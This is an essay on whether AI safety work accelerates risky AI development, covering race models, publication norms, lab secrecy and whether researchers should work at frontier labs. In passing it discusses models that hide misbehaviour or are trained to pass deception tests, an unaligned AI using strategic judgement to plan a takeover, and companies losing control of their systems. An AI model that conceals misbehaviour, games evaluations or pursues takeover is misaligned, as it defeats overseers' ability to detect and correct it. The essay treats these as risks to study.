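Suppose researchers show that every new model needs two more months of testing. A cautious lab does the tests, while a reckless one skips them, releases first and attracts more investment. The reckless lab also has better AI to help build its next model, so its lead grows, and the most powerful AI ends up with the lab least likely to handle it safely.

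The first premise is plausible, especially as AI does more of the research. But even by the post's account, the leading labs have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Followers can also catch up, as Kimi K3 nearly did, so an early lead doesn't always grow.

The post describes its second premise as perhaps the weakest. Testing takes time and computing power, and a lab may lose money by refusing contracts on safety grounds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model of the competition, assumes that whatever a firm spends on safety it can't spend on speed, so it can't be used as evidence that this trade-off exists. Some safety methods also improve the product, as rewarding correct reasoning steps did in OpenAI's maths experiment.

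*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which businesses that build on an AI system will pay its developer more for a safer one, because accidents cost them money. In that model, competition among these businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the rush to release models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Both arguments work best for faults that a customer would notice and pay to avoid, and less well for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, since no customer could buy protection from it.

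The third premise is nearly true by definition, but it treats caution as a fixed trait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. A cautious lab that loses its place might therefore become reckless too. A reckless lab in the lead also isn't always the worst outcome. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that in many versions of its model, it was safer to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more cautious one would sacrifice less safety to keep up.

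The fourth premise was tested on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on the safety of the most capable models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies have very different reputations for caution, but they all accepted the same standards without a law requiring them to.

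But companies may accept the standard without meeting it. The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the less cautious companies do only what looks good, adoption will be uneven after all.

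Even if companies adopt safety advances, risk may not fall. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model in which competing companies trade safety against performance. In the model, the systems they release after a safety breakthrough can be just as risky as before. This is another case of risk compensation, which competition makes stronger.

### What a common rule would change

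*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market, but all the labs share the added danger.

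| Policy in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race, with 5% of computing power spent on safety | 75.0% |
| Labs race, with 25% spent on safety | 53.6% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs as a group | 4.1% |

The race takes 18 months, while the same progress takes 69 months under the common rule. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show how the parts of the argument fit together. In this model, more safety work reduces the danger, contrary to the P(doom) post, but slowing every lab reduces it far more.

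If only one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others slow down too, but only part of the way. Gan warns that this result depends on how the market rewards the winner, so under other assumptions rivals might not slow at all. The White House accord's audits might reduce risk, but Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before because the accord doesn't limit speed.

A rule that applies to all companies also depends on safety research. A regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented, or block a dangerous release without a way to measure the danger. An auditor who checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon uses methods that safety researchers developed. Safety research may therefore let regulators hold reckless companies to a standard later, even if those companies can ignore the research now.

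The P(doom) post largely accepts this. In its most hopeful scenario, researchers and policymakers write safety standards together and governments enforce them. It recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets, though it would move money from research if necessary. Its argument supports doing more policy work more strongly than it supports doing less research.

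### Labs founded because of safety concerns

Worries about AI risk also helped motivate the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Guest and colleagues base this claim on news coverage, which is reasonable evidence of what the founders cared about but doesn't show how much these worries mattered compared with ambition, curiosity or money.

Fear of AI can lead people to build it if they believe somebody will build it anyway, because it then seems better for careful people to get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar argument about countries. Both have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing very advanced AI before authoritarian states do.

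Whether Anthropic's founders sped up AI depends on what they would have done otherwise. Without Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his colleagues might have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger, but OpenAI would have had one fewer serious competitor. In Gan's model, each additional lab makes every lab race harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* likewise finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

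Anthropic also employs nearly a third of the safety researchers that Glass.ai counted at four labs. Some of them would have done similar work elsewhere, and others might never have entered the field. Guest and colleagues do not assess how much each lab contributes to capabilities relative to alignment.

Founding a frontier lab probably speeds up AI more than almost any safety paper could, though the exact effect can't be known. Most of that speedup comes from deliberate capabilities work, so in the three-factor estimate the founders belong with people who advance capabilities on purpose, whatever their reasons. Their example is a stronger argument against building frontier models for the sake of safety than against doing safety research.

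However, the safety field spread the ideas that inspired them. Guest and colleagues suggest offsetting this effect by giving companies less reason to fear being left behind, for example through commitments to share the benefits of powerful AI.

### AI systems that do safety research

Labs hope that AI will do much of the safety research, but a system that can design an experiment on deception can probably also design one on faster training. Its owner decides how to use it, and a lab with a thousand automated researchers could just as easily assign 950 of them to capabilities. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher as capable as a human one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

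Even an equal split between safety and capabilities research might favour capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If a model can hide its misbehaviour, a falling rate of observed misbehaviour might mean either that the model has become safer or that it has become better at hiding what it does.

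Suppose a capabilities project spends 90% of its time running experiments and 10% judging the results, while a safety project spends half its time on each. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast and does nothing for the judging, the two projects need these shares of their original time:

capabilities project: 0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 = 0.19

safety project: 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55

With these invented numbers, the capabilities project is now more than five times as fast, while the safety project is less than twice as fast. The pattern fits the evidence from 2026, when AI was much better at solving safety problems that benchmarks could score than at choosing between research proposals.

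Nobody has published good data on whether AI helps safety teams less than other teams. Chan and colleagues propose three ways for companies to find out:

- They could compare AI's progress on safety research tasks with its progress on capabilities research tasks. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so somebody would have to write more safety tasks.
- They could run trials that compare humans, AI systems, and teams of both on each kind of task. These would give better evidence but cost much more.
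- They could regularly ask staff how much AI speeds up their work, then compare safety teams with the teams that train new models. This is cheap, but people may misjudge their own productivity.

### Speeding up only the skills that safety needs

One response is to improve the AI abilities that safety research needs most. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny proposed that developers try to make AI capable of fully automating safety work sooner relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities. Such an AI would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and vague conceptual questions. They think handing research over to a less capable model is safer, so it would help if that model acquired the right skills early. They acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

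Wei Dai, who writes about AI strategy, has suggested that an AI with better strategic judgement might realise that rapid self-improvement was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that if the AI were not aligned, this judgement would also make it better at planning a takeover.

The main objection is that safety and capabilities research share many bottlenecks. Current models reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing these weaknesses would help a model judge alignment proposals, but also help it choose the next training method.

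Improvements in one kind of reasoning also tend to carry over to others. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated maths tests. Asking a model to "think step by step", a seemingly minor trick, improved answers to many kinds of problem and helped to inspire later reasoning models. Training a model to be better at philosophy might also make it better at planning experiments.

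Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power. Even a brilliant automated researcher would be of little use if people couldn't trust its results. Critics of the proposal therefore prefer to work on trust directly, for example by making models less able to tell when they are being tested.

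Supporters sometimes reply that labs already spend so much on capabilities that a few outsiders could hardly add anything. This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that labs have neglected these skills and that outsiders could easily improve them. If the skills matter for both safety and capabilities research, an easy improvement that labs have missed would help capabilities too.

The objection may still overstate how closely the two skills are linked. Claude Opus 5 became good at choosing experiments in AI development without becoming good at judging safety proposals. That strengthens the case for training models specifically to judge safety proposals, but it doesn't show whether such training would also make them better at capabilities research.

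## Publishing results and taking jobs at frontier labs

A single safety researcher can do little about how fast the industry moves, but can decide which results to publish and where to work. Published results reach capabilities researchers as well as the safety researchers who need them. A researcher who takes a safety job at a frontier lab gets access to the most capable models, and the lab gains another talented employee.

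### Choosing who reads a result

In 2023 two safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, proposed a way to decide whether to publish findings in mechanistic interpretability. They favored publishing by default because it lets people build on each other's work, helps newcomers get noticed, draws academics into the field, and makes researchers more careful, since others will check what they write. They would hold a finding back only if it seemed likely to advance capabilities more than alignment, and they thought findings varied too much for a general rule.

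A finding can help capabilities researchers in several ways. It could improve a model directly, though Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case. It could give designers an idea, as induction heads did for H3. Or it could give them a tool, such as a way to check after each training run whether a model has learned a particular concept. Publishing can also do harm without making any model more capable. If researchers publish a test for deception, companies may train models to pass it, which would make a pass much weaker evidence that a model isn't deceptive. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tests of research taste secret for a similar reason.

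Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution about publishing because a researcher who waits can still publish later, but can't take back a published result. They also thought a few findings have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

They recommended matching the audience to the risk, which they called differential publishing. In order of increasing reach, the options are:

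1. a private draft for a few trusted colleagues
2. a post on a forum such as LessWrong, where many readers care about alignment
3. a preprint that academics will read and cite
4. a paper at a major conference

The order is rough, since a forum post can spread widely on social media. Hobbhahn and Chan thought general discoveries about how networks work were the riskiest, because they can lead to new designs. They considered tools that detect something inside a model less risky, and thought another example of a known mechanism carried very little risk.

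### Soares and Nanda on secrecy

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, thinks interpretability researchers will eventually have to stop publishing. He supports their work, and in 2023 he guessed that they were not yet close to making AI much more capable. But he expected that if they ever understood neural networks well enough to help make AI safe, they would come across serious capability improvements first. He wanted a group of people at different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important for capabilities researchers to stop publishing.

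The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wanted a large and thriving field, even if it included academics excited about capabilities. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help somebody build a more capable model, but that tracing every indirect effect would paralyse them. In his view the choice of topic matters more, because research that would be harmful to publish usually should not have been done at all. Stephen Casper largely agreed and added that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in it.

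Hobbhahn, Chan and Nanda all told newcomers to worry less about speeding up AI. A first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone improve AI by accident. Newcomers also need finished work to show employers, so keeping their results secret would hurt their job prospects while preventing almost no harm.

Some critics thought even excellent research should have stayed private. James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformers but thought publishing it was harmful because it inspired designs such as Hyena. He would have recruited researchers through invitation-only workshops instead. Nanda answered that publishing such work attracts many researchers to interpretability. Another commenter argued that interpretability tools improve because thousands of people use and fix them. This commenter would accept AI being six months further ahead in five years if everyone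 could then look inside their models fairly easily.

The argument about tools is convincing for software but weaker for an idea that a small group could develop alone. The evidence so far supports Nanda, since knowing about induction heads probably saved the designers of H3 a few months at most. But it is also consistent with Soares's view, because he expected little harm at this stage. His plan's weakness is that researchers would have to recognise the danger before publishing the result that created it.

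### MIRI's experience of secrecy

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. It worried that a better understanding of AI could help people build it sooner, and it wanted its researchers to follow ideas without constantly asking whether each one was safe to share. At the end of 2020, MIRI said its main new line of research had largely failed. It has since turned mostly to policy and public communication. Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a 2026 meeting in Washington at which about six members of Congress dropped in to ask questions (*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*).

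MIRI's research might have failed even if MIRI had published it, so its failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But secrecy made it harder for outsiders to spot errors or build on partial results, and they still can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm. If the research produced nothing useful, it probably contained little that would have been dangerous to publish.

### One finding and three ways to publish it

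Suppose a researcher named Ines discovers that a small group of attention heads marks the sentences a language model relies on when it answers a question about a long document. She builds a probe that reads these heads and flags answers the model has made up. She also notices that a designer could use the heads to skip most of the document, so processing long texts would take much less computation.

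By Hobbhahn and Chan's standards, the probe is fairly safe to publish and the insight about cost is risky. Ines can compare her options by estimating how many hours each would bring forward safety research and AI itself. The three-factor estimate guessed that an hour of faster AI does ten times as much harm as an hour of faster safety research does good, so:

net benefit = hours of safety research − 10 × hours of AI progress

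Suppose that publishing everything would speed up safety research by 30 hours and AI by two. Showing the work only to trusted colleagues would bring half the safety benefit, with a 10% chance that the idea leaks. Publishing the probe and sharing the rest privately would speed up safety research by 25 hours, but the probe would hint at where to look, which would lead to a quarter of the capability gain. The last column assumes that labs would soon find the saving themselves, so each option speeds up AI only a quarter as much.

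| Option | Safety research | AI progress | Net benefit | Net benefit if labs would soon find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 30 hours | 2 hours | 10 | 25 |
| Show trusted colleagues only | 15 hours | 0.2 hours | 13 | 14.5 |
| Publish the probe, share the rest privately | 25 hours | 0.5 hours | 20 | 23.75 |

Labs have many people looking for ways to cut costs, so the last column may be closer to the truth, and in that column publishing everything does slightly better. But Ines can't be sure how long the labs would take to find the saving. Publishing only the probe is only slightly worse if they would find it soon, and much better if they wouldn't, and she can still publish the rest later. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why she should ask a senior colleague how likely others are to find the same thing.

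### What companies keep secret

Commercial secrecy has done part of what Soares wanted, since the leading closed labs no longer publish their models' designs. They also hold back some models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether some new models should be kept for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals but wouldn't necessarily slow the labs, which could still use them for research.

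Secrecy would also hide the danger from everyone else. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton wants companies to disclose safety incidents, near misses and how fast their models are improving. Keeping risks secret mainly protects the company. It could publish most of this information without revealing its methods for building a better model, and keeping those secret may slow the spread of capabilities.

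Employees' opinions can also be hard to get. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former lab staff about the risk of human extinction, and Mowshowitz writes that such interviews are usually with former employees. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

### Bengio's appeal to lab employees

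Safety teams at frontier labs want experienced iterators and can offer them models and computing power that few other employers have. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked such researchers to leave these labs. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is a letter to the researchers he trained and others who learned from his work.

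Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company or country must reach self-improving AI first because only it can be trusted, since he thinks none is ready to build such AI safely. He also warns about motivated reasoning, saying he played down the danger of his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

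He acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that lab employees have. In a later CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said more mildly that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

Bengio is also recruiting. The letter promotes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and says it lacks time and people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Recruiting for LawZero doesn't make his argument wrong, and it gives at least some of his readers an alternative to working at a frontier lab. Geoffrey Irving, who built the OpenAI team that first tried RLHF on language models, had argued in July for taking jobs at nonprofits and in government.

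The letter is more convincing about the race than about what one departure would achieve. If one safety researcher leaves, the company continues with one fewer safety researcher. Leaving does good if the researcher's new work is more valuable, if many others leave too, or if the departure changes what the public and governments do.

By contrast, when researchers who build the models leave, capabilities work loses their skills. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, specialised in training new models, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

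### The case for staying

A year before Bengio's letter, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, gave one of the fullest defences of joining a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he says he wanted to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and to test his ideas about alignment against the reality of building AI.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Some useful things, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, are possible only for companies with frontier models, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. But he doesn't think the decision whether to work there depends on the company's overall effect, because a safety researcher could do good inside a harmful company, and he believes he knows people who do.

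His defence comes with serious reservations. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. He says that in a wiser world, nobody would let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argues that too many of its competitors don't want to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, they would welcome their better odds of winning and find it easier to recruit. He thinks a careful company can do more good by developing safety measures that take few resources and that others might copy. Bengio would presumably answer that a careful company in the lead is still unprepared. They could both be right, since the race might be somewhat safer with Anthropic in it and still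 be dangerous.

### Legitimacy, pay and free speech

Critics worry that respected safety researchers make a company look more responsible than it is. Carlsmith accepts that people may read his move to Anthropic as an endorsement, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent this. That helps with readers who look him up, but a customer or legislator may only notice that the company employs many people who worry about safety.

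A job can also change what people say and think. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get the company's approval for what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave. This matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News.

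*The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that such pressures have made the whole field too friendly to the labs. According to Douglas, the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has never directly funded campaigns to pause AI. Douglas has also heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a lab, and of others worrying about antagonising Anthropic. These are one person's impressions, but the problem is plausible, because junior researchers have good reason to keep criticism to themselves if the best-paid jobs and most of the grants come from people who work closely with labs.

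### How much influence employees have

Employees have some power because companies fear losing them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Wiblin argues that pressure from staff and outsiders has achieved a lot with modest effort. His examples include a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would have let the federal government halt training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court, and each order would have expired after 45 days. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limits what states can do, but it had not agreed to let states halt training, and Wiblin urged its employees to keep objecting.

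Other cases are less encouraging. Alex Turner, one of MATS's examples of a connector, got more than 250 Google colleagues to back a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative to a military contract. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he resigned after Google signed a deal that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers at once. Wiblin considers the company's reasons weak, based on the researchers' account. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but did not explain it.

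Resigning publicly can have more effect than objecting privately. After Coxon left Anthropic, several people still there publicly agreed about the danger. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) describes this as a difference from earlier resignations. David Shor, a pollster, reported that AI had gained as much importance for American voters in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues. Coxon's resignation probably contributed to the increase, along with the attack on Hugging Face.

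Resigning with a public warning may have less effect as more people do it. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, admitted when he resigned that such warnings had become something of a cliché. People also listen to former employees because they have seen the company from the inside, so the attention these warnings get is a reason to take a job at a lab as well as a reason to leave it.

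Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours passes on similar advice from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios in which AI advances very soon. Zabel recommends influencing companies either as an employee or as an outside advocate. She thinks that how people already at a lab speak up might matter more than anything else they do there. Rodriguez adds that this influence will last only until AI can do their jobs.

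### Who takes the job instead

Many lab employees feel trapped, according to Benton. If they leave, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Whether leaving helps depends on who the replacement is, and on what both people would otherwise do:

effect of taking the job = (candidate's work there − replacement's work there) + (replacement's work elsewhere − candidate's work elsewhere)

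Suppose a candidate would do safety work worth 10 units at a lab or 6 at a nonprofit. The person the lab would otherwise hire would do 8 units there, but no safety work anywhere else.

| Situation | Calculation | Effect of taking the lab job |
|---|---|---|
| The lab would hire the replacement | (10 − 8) + (0 − 6) | −4 |
| The lab would find nobody else | (10 − 0) + (0 − 6) | +4 |
| The lab would hire the replacement, and the nonprofit has no room for the candidate | (10 − 8) + (0 − 0) | +2 |

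The candidate does better work at the lab in every row, but should still turn down the job in the first row. That row probably fits many junior researchers with a good offer elsewhere, because labs have plenty of strong applicants. The second row is more likely to fit senior posts, where suitable people are scarce. The third row fits junior researchers whom no nonprofit has time to supervise.

If a lab would otherwise hire someone who would make its product just as attractive, a safety researcher doesn't speed up AI by taking the job. But researchers who use this argument to dismiss their effect on capabilities can't also claim credit for all their safety work, because the other hire would have done some of it too.

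The calculation leaves out character. Two equally skilled researchers may differ in whether they would object to a dangerous release, and one objection at the right moment could matter more than years of ordinary work. This is the best reason for a safety-minded person to take a job that others could do, provided they would object despite the salary and shares.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

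Nobody has measured whether the answer depends on the type of researcher, though the hiring evidence allows some guesses.

Iterators probably gain the most from working at a lab, because they learn by running experiments and labs have the most computing power. A junior iterator is easy to replace, so much of the job's benefit may come from training for a senior job elsewhere. That plan becomes riskier as AI takes over routine experiments. Iterators' skills are also the easiest to redirect to product work, so it makes sense to ask before accepting a job whether the company can move people off safety work.

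A connector is harder to replace, because another person in the same job would ask different questions. At a lab, a connector might redirect the work of dozens of people, but might also find it hard to pursue a question whose answer could delay a release. So independence seems more valuable for connectors, unless they need to test their ideas on unreleased models. Even then, METR and Apollo Research now offer a few people that access without a job at the lab.

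Amplifiers have the strongest case for working outside the labs. A good manager may let a growing nonprofit take on five to ten researchers who would otherwise have no supervisor, while a lab can more easily pay for another manager. The exception is a lab safety team that has money and good applicants but nobody to manage them, a situation Anthropic's interpretability team reported being in in 2024.
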